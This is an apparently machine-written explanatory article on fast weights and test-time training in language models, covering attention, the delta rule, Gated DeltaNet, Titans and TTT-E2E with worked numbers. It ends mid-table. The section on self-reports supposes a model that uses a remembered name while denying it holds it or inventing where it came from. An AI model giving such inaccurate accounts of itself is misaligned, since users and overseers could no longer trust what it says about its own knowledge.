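# Fast weights and test-time training as memory a model cannot directly inspect

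## Where a language model keeps what it has read

Fast weights are parameters of a neural network that change as the network reads a text, storing information about it. One way to change them is test-time training, in which the network takes small learning steps on the user's input during use. A standard language model instead keeps a separate record for every word it has read, so its memory grows with the text. Fast weights take up the same space however long the text is, but all the words end up in one block of numbers, with no separate entry for any one fact.

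### One sentence through a transformer

Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model gives every possible next word a probability. A program then picks a word, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The model actually predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, most tokens match a word fairly closely.

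Suppose a user types "My name is Ana" and, twenty messages later, "What is my name?" To answer correctly, the model has to assign "Ana" a high probability even though the word may be thousands of tokens back.

The standard network for this job is the transformer. It replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, put the number of layers at 12 to 96 or more. Each layer adds something to every token's vector. The vector for "Ana" starts out the same in any text and gradually comes to reflect the sentence around it. The numbers the network computes along the way for a particular input are called its activations.

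Attention is the only step in a layer that carries information from one token's position to another's. In these models it runs one way, from earlier tokens to later ones. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three matrices and gets three further vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. The key works as an address, the value is what the layer stores under that address, and the query serves to look something up. To work out what the token at position i should receive, the layer compares its query with the key of every token j up to and including i:

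score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

The dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results, and d is the length of the key vector. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive shares αᵢⱼ that add up to 1. The output is the average of the values, weighted by those shares:

output(i) = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

For example, suppose the query at the end of "What is my name?" scores 0, 1, 0 and 4 against the keys of "My", "name", "is" and "Ana", ignoring the other tokens. Softmax raises e (about 2.72) to each score, which gives 1, 2.7, 1 and 54.6, and divides each result by the total. "Ana" gets 92% of the weight, so the output at the end of the question is mostly the value stored for "Ana". A real model spreads this work over many parallel copies of attention, called heads. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 128 heads in each of its 126 layers.

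A key or value never changes once the network has computed it, because no later token can affect an earlier one. The software that runs the model therefore saves keys and values in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them for each new token. As *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes, the model first processes the whole prompt and fills the cache. It then handles one new token at a time, adding that token's keys and values to the cache and comparing its query with all the stored keys. *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries* (2026) puts the size of the cache at about 80 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters and a context of 128,000 tokens.

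### Weights, and how training changes them

The matrices that produce the queries, keys and values consist of weights, as do the other matrices in the network. Llama 3.1 405B is named for its 405 billion parameters, nearly all of which are weights. Activations differ from one input to the next, but the weights are the same for Ana's conversation as for everyone else's.

Training sets them. The network goes through a stretch of text and gives a probability to each next token, and a formula called the loss measures how badly it did. For one token the loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. If that token was "Ana" and it got a probability of 0.10, the loss is 2.30. Calculus then yields a slope for every weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. The full set of slopes is the gradient, and a gradient step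 moves every weight a small distance the other way:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

On the same text, "Ana" might now get a probability of 0.12, for a loss of 2.12. Llama's developers repeated such steps over more than 15 trillion tokens. Developers often then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of texts.

After training, the weights ordinarily stop changing. A model can still pick up a new task from examples in its prompt, but this in-context learning, as Jurafsky and Martin define it, involves no gradient step. In an ordinary chatbot, Ana's name passes through the activations and the cache without changing the weights.

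### Slow and fast weights

Slow weights are set during training and stay fixed during use, while fast weights keep changing as the model reads. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, describe a network in which a slow net computes changes to a fast net's weights as each token comes in. They compare it with two other designs by what each carries forward from token to token. An older kind of recurrent network carries a single vector, a transformer carries a growing set of keys and values, and the fast-weight network carries one matrix of fixed size. In the simplest version of the fast-weight network, each token adds a product of its key and value to that matrix.

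Other designs store what they read by taking gradient steps, as in ordinary training, but on the text the user has just supplied. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) treats this as a special case of fast weights, on the grounds that the most relevant data to learn from often includes the input itself. The inner loop updates the fast weights on the current sequence, both in training and in use. The outer loop sets the slow weights during training. According to *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026), the slow weights stay fixed once the model is in use.

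Released models already have this kind of memory. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) worked with Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model in which six layers use full attention and 18 keep a state of fixed size. Together, those 18 layers store 4,718,592 numbers, however long the conversation is. They follow an update rule called Gated DeltaNet, which Irie and Gershman list as a form of fast-weight programming. A chat with Ana would therefore leave traces in both a cache and fast weights.

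### Three places for one fact

*MemOS* (2025), a design for managing the memory of AI systems, divides that memory into plain text, activations (mainly the key-value cache) and parameters. Any of the three could store the fact that the user's name is Ana.

| Where the fact sits | What the system stores | How long it lasts | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | The words "My name is Ana" | As long as someone keeps the text and supplies it again | Anyone who can open the text |
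| Key-value cache | Keys and values for each token, at every attention layer | Usually one session | Whoever runs the model, with some work; the model draws on it through attention |
| A change in weights | Small shifts in many numbers, which other facts share | One sequence for typical fast weights; indefinitely after fine-tuning | Anyone with the weights can see the numbers, but making sense of them takes a trained tool |

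Much of what companies sell as memory belongs in the first row. ChatGPT's memory feature stores personal details and stated preferences, and Fu and colleagues describe how a deployed service adds such context to the prompt with each request. If a stored name is wrong, someone can find the line and correct it.

The cache can be read, although it looks unreadable. Fu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a provider holding the cache could recover the user's prompt from a single layer, because the entries match the tokens one for one. But deleting the entry for "Ana" can still leave traces of the name in later entries, because every token after "Ana" may have drawn on it through attention. Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Memory for Large Language Models* that systems typically discard the entries once the session ends.

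Surveys disagree about what to call this middle case. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) and *MemOS* count the cache as activation memory, while *Learning to Remember* (2026) counts it as parametric memory, along with edits to the weights. The first label fits the mechanism better, because the cached keys and values are saved activations. The surveys agree on the practical difference, since *Learning to Remember* also treats caches as lasting for a session and weight edits as able to outlive it. *Learning to Remember* adds that memory inside the model is often less transparent and harder to edit safely than memory outside it.

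How long a change in weights lasts depends on who made it and how. Fine-tuning a model on Ana's name makes a change that lasts until someone trains the model again or restores the old weights. Fast weights are not always persistent. Zhoubian and colleagues use that word for Titans, a design with a memory module that learns during use, and write that such modules can accumulate information across episodes. But in the large-chunk design described in *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026), the fast weights return to their learned starting values between sequences. They still hold Ana's name after the sentence that contained it, but the name is lost before the next conversation unless an operator changes the arrangement and saves the state.

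Reading the fact out of a weight change is the hard part. The natural place to look is the weight difference, the changed weights minus the earlier ones, but none of its numbers is labeled "name". Yet the information can be surprisingly easy to recover. Fu and colleagues invented 128 people and gave a small model, Granite-4.0-H-350M, histories that contained one of four private conditions. They then took a random sample of 8,192 numbers from the model's recurrent state, 0.149% of the whole, and reduced each to an integer from 0 to 8. They fitted a simple classifier on 96 of the people and tested it on the other 32, whose histories used different wording. It identified the correct condition 68.8% of the time in one run and 82.8% in another, where guessing would give 25%.

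This counts as a measurement on fast weights if one accepts Irie and Gershman's view that state-space models with a matrix for a state, such as Mamba-2, are fast-weight programmers. The task was also easier than finding "Ana", a name that nobody has listed in advance, because the classifier had labelled examples and chose among four known answers. The result does show that blending many tokens together does not make a fact private. Deleting the text does not help either, because the fact's earlier contribution remains in any state that the service goes on using, and there is no separate entry to delete.

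### What the model can say about it

A self-report is a model's statement about its own states, knowledge, history or behaviour. "You told me your name at the start of this conversation" and "I have no record of your name" are self-reports, but "Your name is Ana" is a statement about the user. If the sentence in which the user gave her name is still in the prompt, the model can attend to it and even quote it. If only the weights hold the name, running the input through them may be enough to produce "Ana", but this uses the memory without inspecting it. The model could then give the right name and still deny having that information, or invent a story about where the name came from.

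Can memory held in weights change a model's behavior even if the model cannot describe that memory? If so, what would that mean for a model that keeps learning, since its description of itself might go out of date each time its weights change?

An experiment by Fu and colleagues gives direct evidence that fast weights help decide a model's answers. They gave a model pairs of histories that shared the same public text but differed in a rule for how to respond. Before the next query, they swapped in the recurrent state from the other history and left the attention cache unchanged. The model's preference between the two responses shifted. The experiment did not test whether the model could report what it had learned. Most research that does test this uses ordinary fine-tuning, which makes lasting changes to a model before it is used. Those findings apply to fast weights only by analogy, and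 the analogy is weakest for memory that a model writes in a single pass and loses when the sequence ends.

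## Fast-weight programmers and how they store a pair

In a fast-weight programmer, a slow network rewrites the weights of a fast one. The design dates from the early 1990s, and several recent language models use a descendant of it in about three quarters of their layers.

### How the idea developed

By the 1980s some researchers saw fixed weights as a limitation. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) describes two early alternatives. In 1981 von der Malsburg proposed multiplying each slow weight by a second, fast-changing one. Hinton and Plaut (1987) added the two instead, and used the sum to study retraining. Irie and Gershman point out that Hinton and Plaut's two sets of weights differed only in their learning rates, and that the same gradient descent trained both. No part of the network learned how to write the fast weights.

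Schmidhuber (1991, 1992) supplied that part by using gradient descent to train the slow network to make useful changes to the fast one. A fast network with a million weights would seem to need a million outputs from the slow one. Schmidhuber avoided this by using the outer product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in another, so two vectors of a thousand numbers each can specify a million changes. Kohonen and others had built memories from outer products by the early 1970s, but these only linked patterns that someone gave the system, whereas Schmidhuber's slow network learned to produce both vectors itself.

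The link to attention came later. Ba and colleagues (2016) showed that a fast-weight network that uses the same internal vector as both key and value computes a form of attention over its own past. Katharopoulos and colleagues (2020) arrived at similar algebra by replacing the softmax in a transformer with a simpler function. Schlag and colleagues then showed that the resulting "linear transformer" is a fast-weight programmer of the 1990s type, apart from one division that rescales the output. They also worked out how much such a memory can hold and gave it a better way to correct what it has stored.

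### Adding pairs to a matrix

In the modern version, the slow weights turn each token's vector into a key k, a value v and a query q, just as in a transformer. The layer starts with a matrix W full of zeros. For each token it adds the outer product of the value and the key, and then multiplies the result by the query to get its output:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

yₜ = Wₜqₜ

For example, if each key has two numbers and each value has one, W is a single row of two numbers. We first store the value 10 at the key (1, 0). The outer product is 10 × (1, 0), so W = (10, 0). We then store 5 at the key (0.6, 0.8), which adds (3, 4) and gives W = (13, 4).

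Using the first key as the query gives 13 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 13 instead of the stored value, 10. Using the second key gives 13 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 11 instead of 5.

Both errors occur because the two keys point in partly the same direction, with a dot product of 0.6. A query with the first key returns 10 plus 0.6 × 5, which is 13, and a query with the second returns 5 plus 0.6 × 10, which is 11. This mixing is called interference. If the second key had been (0, 1), at right angles to the first, W would have been (10, 5) and both values would have come back exactly.

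The linear transformer also divides each output by the total overlap between the query and all the stored keys, which is 1.6 for either key here. The two reads become 8.125 and 6.875. Both are now weighted averages of 10 and 5, but they are still wrong.

### How much the matrix can hold

Interference limits how many pairs the memory can store. With two numbers per key, at most two keys can be at right angles to each other, so a third must overlap with at least one of them. Schlag and colleagues point out that, in general, keys of d numbers allow at most d pairs without interference, and a text longer than that can exceed the memory's capacity.

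*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI whose fast-weight layers have 30 heads each. Each key is 96 numbers long, so a head can store up to 96 keys at right angles to one another. The paper compares memory sizes at a context of about 32,000 tokens.

The limit is gradual. If keys and values were random, the stray contributions to a read would typically be about √(n/d) times the size of the wanted value, where n is the number of stored pairs and d is the length of each key. With 96 numbers per key, ten pairs give noise about a third as large as the signal, and 96 pairs give noise as large as the signal. Real keys are not random, because training adjusts the slow weights that produce them and can push apart the keys of facts the model needs to distinguish. Many tokens also don't need a lasting entry.

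A transformer holding the same two pairs can do better, because softmax puts more of the weight on the best-matching key as the query gets longer. Suppose the query is ten times longer, (10, 0). Leaving out the scaling by √d, its scores against the two keys are 10 and 6. Softmax gives the first pair 98% of the weight, and attention returns 9.9. The matrix W = (13, 4) returns 130 for the same query, with 100 from the first pair and 30 from the second, the same proportions as for the shorter query.

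Take the softmax away, and attention's output is the sum of each value times its key's overlap with the query:

Σⱼ vⱼ(kⱼ · q) = (Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ) q

The right-hand side is the matrix W times the query. Irie and Gershman conclude from this identity that, without softmax, a transformer that keeps every key and value can do no more than a matrix of fixed size. So the separate entries in a key-value cache help only because softmax attention can pick one out.

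### The delta rule writes only the correction

Addition's second weakness is that it doesn't replace old values. Suppose a user gives a name and later corrects it, and both statements produce the same key. If the key is (1, 0) and the stored values are 10 and then 5, a lookup returns 15, which matches neither.

Schlag and colleagues replaced addition with the delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff had introduced in 1960 as a method of correcting errors. Before writing, the layer reads what the memory already returns for the new key. It then stores only the difference:

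Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Wₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

The write strength β is a number between 0 and 1 that the slow weights compute for each token. With a key of length 1, a write strength of 1 replaces the old value at that key, and a write strength of 0 leaves the memory unchanged. The formula is equivalent to one gradient step on the squared error of the read.

Now suppose the layer stores the same two pairs with a write strength of 1. The memory starts empty, so the first write is the same as before and gives W = (10, 0). Reading at the second key returns 10 × 0.6 = 6. The target value is 5, so the error is −1, and the layer adds −1 × (0.6, 0.8), which gives W = (9.4, −0.8).

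The second key now returns 9.4 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 5, which is correct. The first returns 9.4, which is much closer to 10 than the 13 that addition gave, but the second write has still introduced an error of 0.6. A write strength of 0.5 would halve that error, so the first key would return 9.7, but the second would return 5.5 instead of 5.

The matrix (10, −1.25) returns both values exactly. The delta rule would approach it if the layer went over the two pairs repeatedly, but the layer processes each pair only once, so the latest write is accurate and the earlier ones become less so. Even perfect writing would not remove the limit on capacity. Once W is (10, −1.25), a query at (0, 1) returns −1.25, and storing any other value there would make at least one of the other two values wrong.

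Unlike addition, the delta rule also computes a write error, which measures how far the new value departs from what the memory already returned. In principle, this error could signal to later layers that a piece of information is new. Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Attention Architectures*, tried passing the error from one fast-weight layer into the value that the next one stores, and found no improvement over matched models without the extra path. Passing the value itself into the network's main stream of vectors helped a little. They measured how well their models, most with 350 million parameters, predicted text. They did not test whether a model could use the error to report that it had just learned something.

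### Forgetting gates

A delta-rule memory can fix one association at a time, but it cannot clear out a stale topic all at once. Gated DeltaNet, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a second number, α, that shrinks the whole matrix before each write:

Wₜ = αₜWₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − αₜWₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

The slow weights also compute α, a number between 0 and 1, for each token. In the running example, an α of 0.9 at the second write shrinks W from (10, 0) to (9, 0). The second key then returns 5.4, so the error is −0.4 and W becomes (8.76, −0.32). The new value comes back as exactly 5 and the old one as 8.76.

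The shrinking compounds with each token. If α stayed constant, an association that later writes didn't change would lose half its strength after about 69 tokens at α = 0.99, or about 690 at α = 0.999. A name given at the start of a long conversation therefore survives only if α stays very close to 1 in some heads, or if later text writes it again.

Gated DeltaNet decays everything in a head at the same rate. Kimi Delta Attention, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives each position in the key its own rate. Starting from W = (9.4, −0.8), it could halve only the second number and leave (9.4, −0.4). The first key would still return 9.4, but the second would return 5.32 instead of its stored value of 5, closer to the 5.64 it would return if the second number decayed to zero. Even selective forgetting can therefore leave a query with an answer that comes mostly from another pair.

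A single number, β, still decides both how much of the old value to remove and how much of the new one to write. In *Gated DeltaNet-2*, Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026) split β into separate gates for erasing and writing. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, and their version did best overall against Gated DeltaNet, Kimi Delta Attention and two designs from the Mamba family. Its advantage was clearest on long texts, where interference should hurt most, including a test of finding one item among several competing keys.

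The same formulas determine how long an error lasts in such a memory. A write changes W only along the current key, so an error in any other direction stays until a later key overlaps with it or the gate fades it. In *STEPQuant*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026) observed this when they stored the fast weights of Qwen3.8-27B, a model from Alibaba's Qwen Team, with fewer bits per number. The rounding errors built up over successive tokens and were larger in heads that forgot more slowly (a rank correlation of about 0.80).

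With 32 bits for each number in its state, Qwen3.8-27B averaged 80.6% on seven tests, mostly of reasoning and coding. Simple rounding to 8 bits cut this to 71.9%, and rounding to 4 bits cut it to 12.7%. Yao and colleagues restored the average to 80.6% with a little over 6 bits per number on average, by giving more precision to the parts of the state that last longest. The slow-forgetting heads best suited to keeping a user's name would thus also retain a wrong entry for a long time.

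### Fast weights in current models

*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) says that such a layer can be understood as a fast-weight memory. The team's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 125 billion parameters, of which 6 billion are active for any one token. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang et al., 2025) introduced Kimi Delta Attention in a much smaller model than Kimi K3, the 2.8-trillion-parameter model that Moonshot later described as built on the same mechanism (Kimi, 2026). Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* calls K3 by far the biggest model with downloadable weights at its release in July 2026, and follows the design through to K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out that November.

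| Model | Fast-weight layers | Remaining layers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo Hybrid 7B | Gated DeltaNet, 3 in 4 | Full attention | Merrill and colleagues |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Gated DeltaNet, 3 in 4 | Full attention, replaced by sparse attention late in training | *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* |
| Kimi Linear | Kimi Delta Attention, 3 in 4 | Full attention | Zhang and colleagues |
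| Kimi K3 | Kimi Delta Attention, 69 of 93 | Full attention | Kimi |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi Delta Attention, 69 of 93 | Sparse attention | Raschka |

Sparse attention compares the query with only some of the earlier tokens. In K3.1 Pro, a learned component picks up to 2,048 tokens for each query, and the tokens it doesn't pick remain available for the next query.

The developers kept some attention because a matrix of fixed size cannot reproduce every earlier token exactly. They replaced the rest partly to save memory. Merrill and colleagues calculate that one Gated DeltaNet layer in Olmo Hybrid stores about 1 mebibyte (roughly a million bytes) however long the text is. At about 32,000 tokens, a layer of standard multi-head attention stores 512 mebibytes, and a common space-saving variant stores 128 mebibytes.

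The saving shrinks when many people use a model at once, because each conversation needs its own copy of the fast weights. Yao and colleagues found that at 70 simultaneous requests, the serving software sets aside more memory for Qwen3.8-27B's fast weights than the model's ordinary weights take up.

Quality has not obviously declined. The Qwen Team trained three versions of a 25-billion-parameter model on the same schedule. The version with full attention in every layer averaged 49.9% on nine benchmarks. The version with Gated DeltaNet in three quarters of its layers averaged 53.8%, although it did slightly worse on one of the two coding tests. A third version, which replaced the Gated DeltaNet layers with attention to only the last 128 tokens, also beat full attention, averaging 51.2%. Some of the gain may therefore come from mixing two kinds of layer rather than from fast weights, and the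 Qwen Team cautions that the comparison does not isolate the cause.

Merrill and colleagues compared Olmo Hybrid on long texts with Olmo 3, a similar model in which three quarters of the layers attend only to a recent window of text. At 4,000 tokens, Olmo 3 led 95.8 to 92.8 on a standard long-context benchmark. At 64,000 tokens, Olmo Hybrid led 76.9 to 70.9 when both models used the same method of extending the context, and by more with another method. So fast weights seem to retain useful information that a short window loses. The comparison doesn't show how they would perform at that length against full attention in every layer, which Olmo 3 does not have.

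The share of a hybrid model's layers that use fast weights is a poor guide to where the model stores any one fact. With the layer sizes from Merrill and colleagues, three Gated DeltaNet layers would hold about 3 mebibytes of fast weights in total, while one multi-head attention layer would hold about 512 mebibytes of cached keys and values at 32,000 tokens. Fast weights would make up less than 1% of what the model stores about the text. If a hybrid model correctly reports that a user gave her name earlier, it may have found the sentence through attention, so the answer alone isn't evidence that the model can report what its fast weights hold.

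## Memory trained while the model reads

The delta rule takes one gradient step on a memory made of a single matrix. Test-time training (TTT) applies the same idea to larger memories, such as a small neural network that learns from the text as the model reads it. Some models built this way predict long texts as well as a transformer with full attention, but they usually fail to repeat a number that appeared tens of thousands of words earlier.

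### A small network inside a layer

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, introduced the TTT layer, which takes the place of attention. Its memory is a small model f with weights W. The layer handles each token in four steps:

1. Three slow matrices turn the token's vector into a key k, a value v and a query q.
2. The layer runs the key through f and measures how far the result is from the value. The loss is ℓ(W) = ‖f(k; W) − v‖², the sum of the squared errors.
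3. It takes a gradient step on the memory: Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η∇ℓ(Wₜ₋₁), where ∇ℓ is the gradient and η is the step size.
4. It runs the query through the updated memory, and f(q; Wₜ) is the layer's output.

This inner loop needs no labelled data, because the key and the value both come from the text. The outer loop trains the three slow matrices so that the whole network predicts the next token well. Through this training, the matrices learn which part of a token's vector to use as the address and which part to store.

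The delta rule is the simplest case. Suppose f multiplies the key by a matrix, so f(k; W) = Wk, and the loss is half the squared error:

ℓ(W) = ½‖Wk − v‖²

The gradient is (Wk − v)kᵀ. A step in the opposite direction gives

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + η(v − Wₜ₋₁k)kᵀ

This is the delta rule with η as the write strength, as *ParaTTT* (Loo, Tumma and colleagues, 2026) also points out. Sun and colleagues leave out the factor of ½, which doubles the gradient, so half the step size gives the same update.

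In the earlier numerical example, a gradient step of size 1 takes the memory from (10, 0) to (9.4, −0.8), just as the delta rule did.

Plain addition is a form of gradient descent too. Sun and colleagues prove that it results from starting with an all-zero matrix and computing every gradient at that matrix instead of at the current weights. An all-zero matrix returns 0 for any key, so the error is always the whole value, and each step adds the full product of value and key. Addition causes more interference because its gradients don't depend on what the memory has already stored.

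In practice, Sun and colleagues compromise between the two. Their layer computes gradients for 16 tokens at a time, using the weights from the end of the previous 16, so the hardware can work in parallel. In a model with 125 million parameters, going from one batch for a whole sequence of 2,048 tokens to batches of 16 cut perplexity (e raised to the average loss, so lower is better) from 14.05 to 12.35, more than any other single change they made.

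### What a deeper memory adds

Once a single matrix has stored values at the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), those two values determine its output for every other key. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) avoids this limit by putting a nonlinear function between two or more matrices. With a large enough hidden layer, it can represent unrelated values at (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), although one gradient step per token may not find the right weights.

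A write to a deeper memory is harder to trace. Consider a memory that multiplies the key by a number w and the result by a number a, leaving out the nonlinear function. One copy has w = 1 and a = 2, another has w = 0.5 and a = 4, and both return 2 for the key 1. Each copy then takes one gradient step of size 0.1 on half the squared error, with 3 as the value to store. For the same key, the first copy now returns 2.52 and the second returns 3.645.

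Both copies received the same pair and made the same error, but their weights changed by different amounts. With a single matrix, the key, the error and the step size fully determine the change. With a deeper memory, the change also depends on the memory's existing weights, so working out what it stored from a text would require the starting weights as well as the weight difference.

Sun and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters with both kinds of memory, the single matrix and the MLP. On books, both TTT versions kept improving their predictions up to 32,000 tokens of context, as a transformer did, while Mamba, a state-space model, stopped improving after about 16,000. For the same amount of computation, the MLP memory did worse than the matrix on short texts and better on long ones. This fits the idea that extra capacity helps only when there is enough to store, though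 later experiments give reason to doubt that trained layers retrieve stored pairs.

The MLP memory was also slow, because each gradient depends on the weights from the previous step. Loo and colleagues sped it up by guessing the gradients for all the tokens and then refining the guesses in parallel. With two rounds of refinement at 4,000 tokens, their method computed the memory's updates 32 times faster than Sun and colleagues' method, with the same error. Models with 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters that used the faster method matched or beat Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 at predicting text, and were better at recalling facts from it.

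Both designs reset at the start of each sequence. Sun and colleagues' layer returns to starting weights that the outer loop has learned. Loo and colleagues store the starting weights separately from the change, which returns to zero. Their memory is therefore literally a weight difference, and anyone running the model could copy it exactly.

### Titans: surprise and forgetting

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, kept the loss of the TTT layer but changed the update. Writing W for the memory's weights again, it has two parts:

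Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ(Wₜ₋₁)

Wₜ = (1 − αₜ)Wₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

Here θ is the step size, η is the share of the previous update that carries over, and α is the share of the memory to erase. (In Gated DeltaNet, α was the share to keep.) The slow weights compute all three for each token.

Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient term "momentary surprise", because the gradient tends to be large when the value is far from what the memory returned. They call the carried-over term "past surprise". "Surprise" here refers to the size of a correction, not to an experience. In ordinary training, the carried-over term is called momentum, and gradually shrinking the weights is called weight decay.

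For example, suppose an empty memory (0, 0) has to store 10 at the key (1, 0), with θ and η both 0.5, no forgetting, and half the squared error as the loss. The first update adds (5, 0). The next two tokens have the key (0, 1) and the value 0, which the memory already returns, so their gradients are zero. But half of the previous update carries over each time, so the memory goes from (5, 0) to (7.5, 0) and then to (8.75, 0). If α had been 0.1 at the second token, the memory would have shrunk to (4.5, 0) and then grown to (7, 0) when the carried-over (2.5, 0) was added.

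Past surprise is used because important tokens can follow a surprising one but produce small gradients themselves. In this example, however, the carry-over strengthens only the pair that caused the surprise and stores nothing about the next two tokens. The distinction is less sharp in a real model, because a later token's vector may already contain information about the earlier one.

Titans computes a number that could indicate that an input is new, but the rest of the network has no direct access to it. A later layer that queries the memory receives the memory's output, not S, the record of recent surprise.

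Titans combines the memory with short-range attention, in one of three ways:

- **Memory as context.** The model splits the text into segments and uses each new segment to query the memory. It puts the retrieved vectors in front of the segment, and attention then runs over both. The output of attention updates the memory.
- **Memory as a gate.** Attention over a recent window and the memory process the same input side by side, and a learned gate combines their outputs.
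- **Memory as a layer.** The memory processes the text first, and attention works on its output.

Only the first arrangement keeps retrieved material in its own positions, where attention can give it more or less weight. In the other two, the material blends into the vectors that carry everything else. All three also place learned vectors before the text. Behrouz and colleagues call these vectors "persistent memory", but the vectors are slow weights and contain no information about the current user.

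### The original results and a reimplementation

The largest language models Behrouz and colleagues tested had 760 million parameters. On Wikipedia text, the gated version had a perplexity of 18.61, compared with 25.21 for a transformer and 19.88 for a hybrid of Gated DeltaNet and attention.

The gap was wider in the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a short string in a long, unrelated text and asks the model for it. At 16,000 tokens, Titans with memory as context found between 95.2% and 98.4% of the strings in each of the three versions of the test. A TTT layer found 88.4% in the easiest version, 4.4% in the next and none in the hardest.

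Each part of the design seemed to help. The memory alone, without attention, was 92.7% accurate on a long-context test. Accuracy fell to 87.1% without past surprise, 85.6% without forgetting and 85.3% when a single matrix replaced the deeper memory.

Behrouz and colleagues had not released their code, so in *Titans Revisited* Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt the model from its description. They had to fill in several gaps, including how many attention heads to use and whether to predict from every segment or only the last. They mostly tested the memory-as-context version, on shorter inputs and partly on different tasks.

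| | Behrouz and colleagues | Di Nepi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length of text | Up to 16,000 tokens in the needle tests, and over 2 million in another test | 128 to 512 tokens |
| Language, against a transformer | Perplexity 19.93 against 25.21 | 5.51% of hidden words correct against 5.58% |
| Film recommendation, against an established model | Not tested | Ranking score 0.437 against 0.445 |
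| Forecasting transformer temperatures, memory alone | Squared error 0.420, against 0.454 for a rival model | Squared error 0.487, against 0.493 for the same rival |

The rebuilt Titans model lost most of its advantage over the baselines, but the memory still helped. Without it, the model got 5.23% of hidden words right instead of 5.51%. In film recommendation, an attention-only version scored 0.342, compared with 0.437 for the full model. Di Nepi and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall against the baselines to cutting the input into short segments, which the memory only partly made up for.

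The original and reimplementation results can be compared directly only on the forecasting task. The rival model also did worse in the reimplementation, so some of the gap between the two sets of results comes from the set-up and not from Titans. Even so, the memory's lead over that rival fell from 0.034 to about 0.005. The reimplementation's longest input was 512 tokens, so it provides little evidence about the original claims for long texts.

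Di Nepi and colleagues also froze the rest of the network and kept training only the memory, using the same key-value loss. Accuracy changed only in the fourth decimal place over 50 passes through the data, then slowly fell. They suggest that the frozen slow weights may keep producing keys and values that no longer suit the changed memory. If so, leaving such a memory on for months would not be enough for the model to keep learning usefully.

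### Training on the next token

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, published in December 2025, describes TTT-E2E, a design that drops the keys and values from the memory's loss. It starts from an ordinary transformer whose attention covers only the last 8K tokens. As the model reads, it predicts each next token, as it did in its original training. After every 1K tokens, it averages the gradients of the prediction losses and takes one gradient step.

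Each transformer block contains attention and an MLP, and TTT-E2E updates the MLPs only in the last quarter of the blocks. It freezes the attention layers because updating them made training unstable. Each updated block also has a second MLP that stays fixed during use, to protect what the model learned in training. In a model with 760 million parameters, the fast weights total 88 million numbers, compared with 4.7 million in the fast-weight layers of the larger Qwen3.5-2B.

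Suppose the text contains "My name is Ana". A TTT layer would store a value at a key, whereas TTT-E2E adjusts its weights so that "Ana" becomes slightly more likely after "My name is". Whether this adjustment helps the model answer "What is my name?" depends on how it generalises to other wording.

The outer loop takes the inner steps on each training text, as if a user had supplied it, and then adjusts the starting weights to lower the resulting loss. Dynamic evaluation, an older method, also takes gradient steps on the text during use, but on a model that was not trained for them. These steps barely helped a toy transformer with no attention, which sees only the latest token. With trained starting weights, the same steps let the toy model predict sequences of 128 tokens almost as well as one with full attention.

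Changing the loss also helped in larger models. At 760 million parameters and 8K tokens, a model with no test-time training had a loss of 2.827, compared with 2.818 for the key-value version and 2.805 for TTT-E2E.

With 3 billion parameters and a context of 128K tokens, TTT-E2E predicted the text of books better than a transformer with full attention and processed the prompt 2.7 times faster. The same transformer with an 8K window and no updates did worst. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba 2, each combined with an 8K window, fell further behind full attention as the text grew longer, but TTT-E2E kept its lead.

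Part of that lead does not come from memory, because TTT-E2E was already ahead in the first 1K tokens, before its first update. The paper's explanation is that full attention must use one set of weights for the whole text, while TTT-E2E's starting weights only have to suit the opening. Varying the number of layers updated gives better evidence for memory. In a 24-layer model, updating one or three layers was not enough to keep pace with full attention on longer texts, but updating six was.

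### Gist without detail

The needle-in-a-haystack test gave the opposite result. These are the scores of the 3-billion-parameter models at 128K tokens, where 1 is perfect:

| Hidden string | Full attention | 8K window only | Gated DeltaNet with 8K window | TTT-E2E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass key | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Number | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
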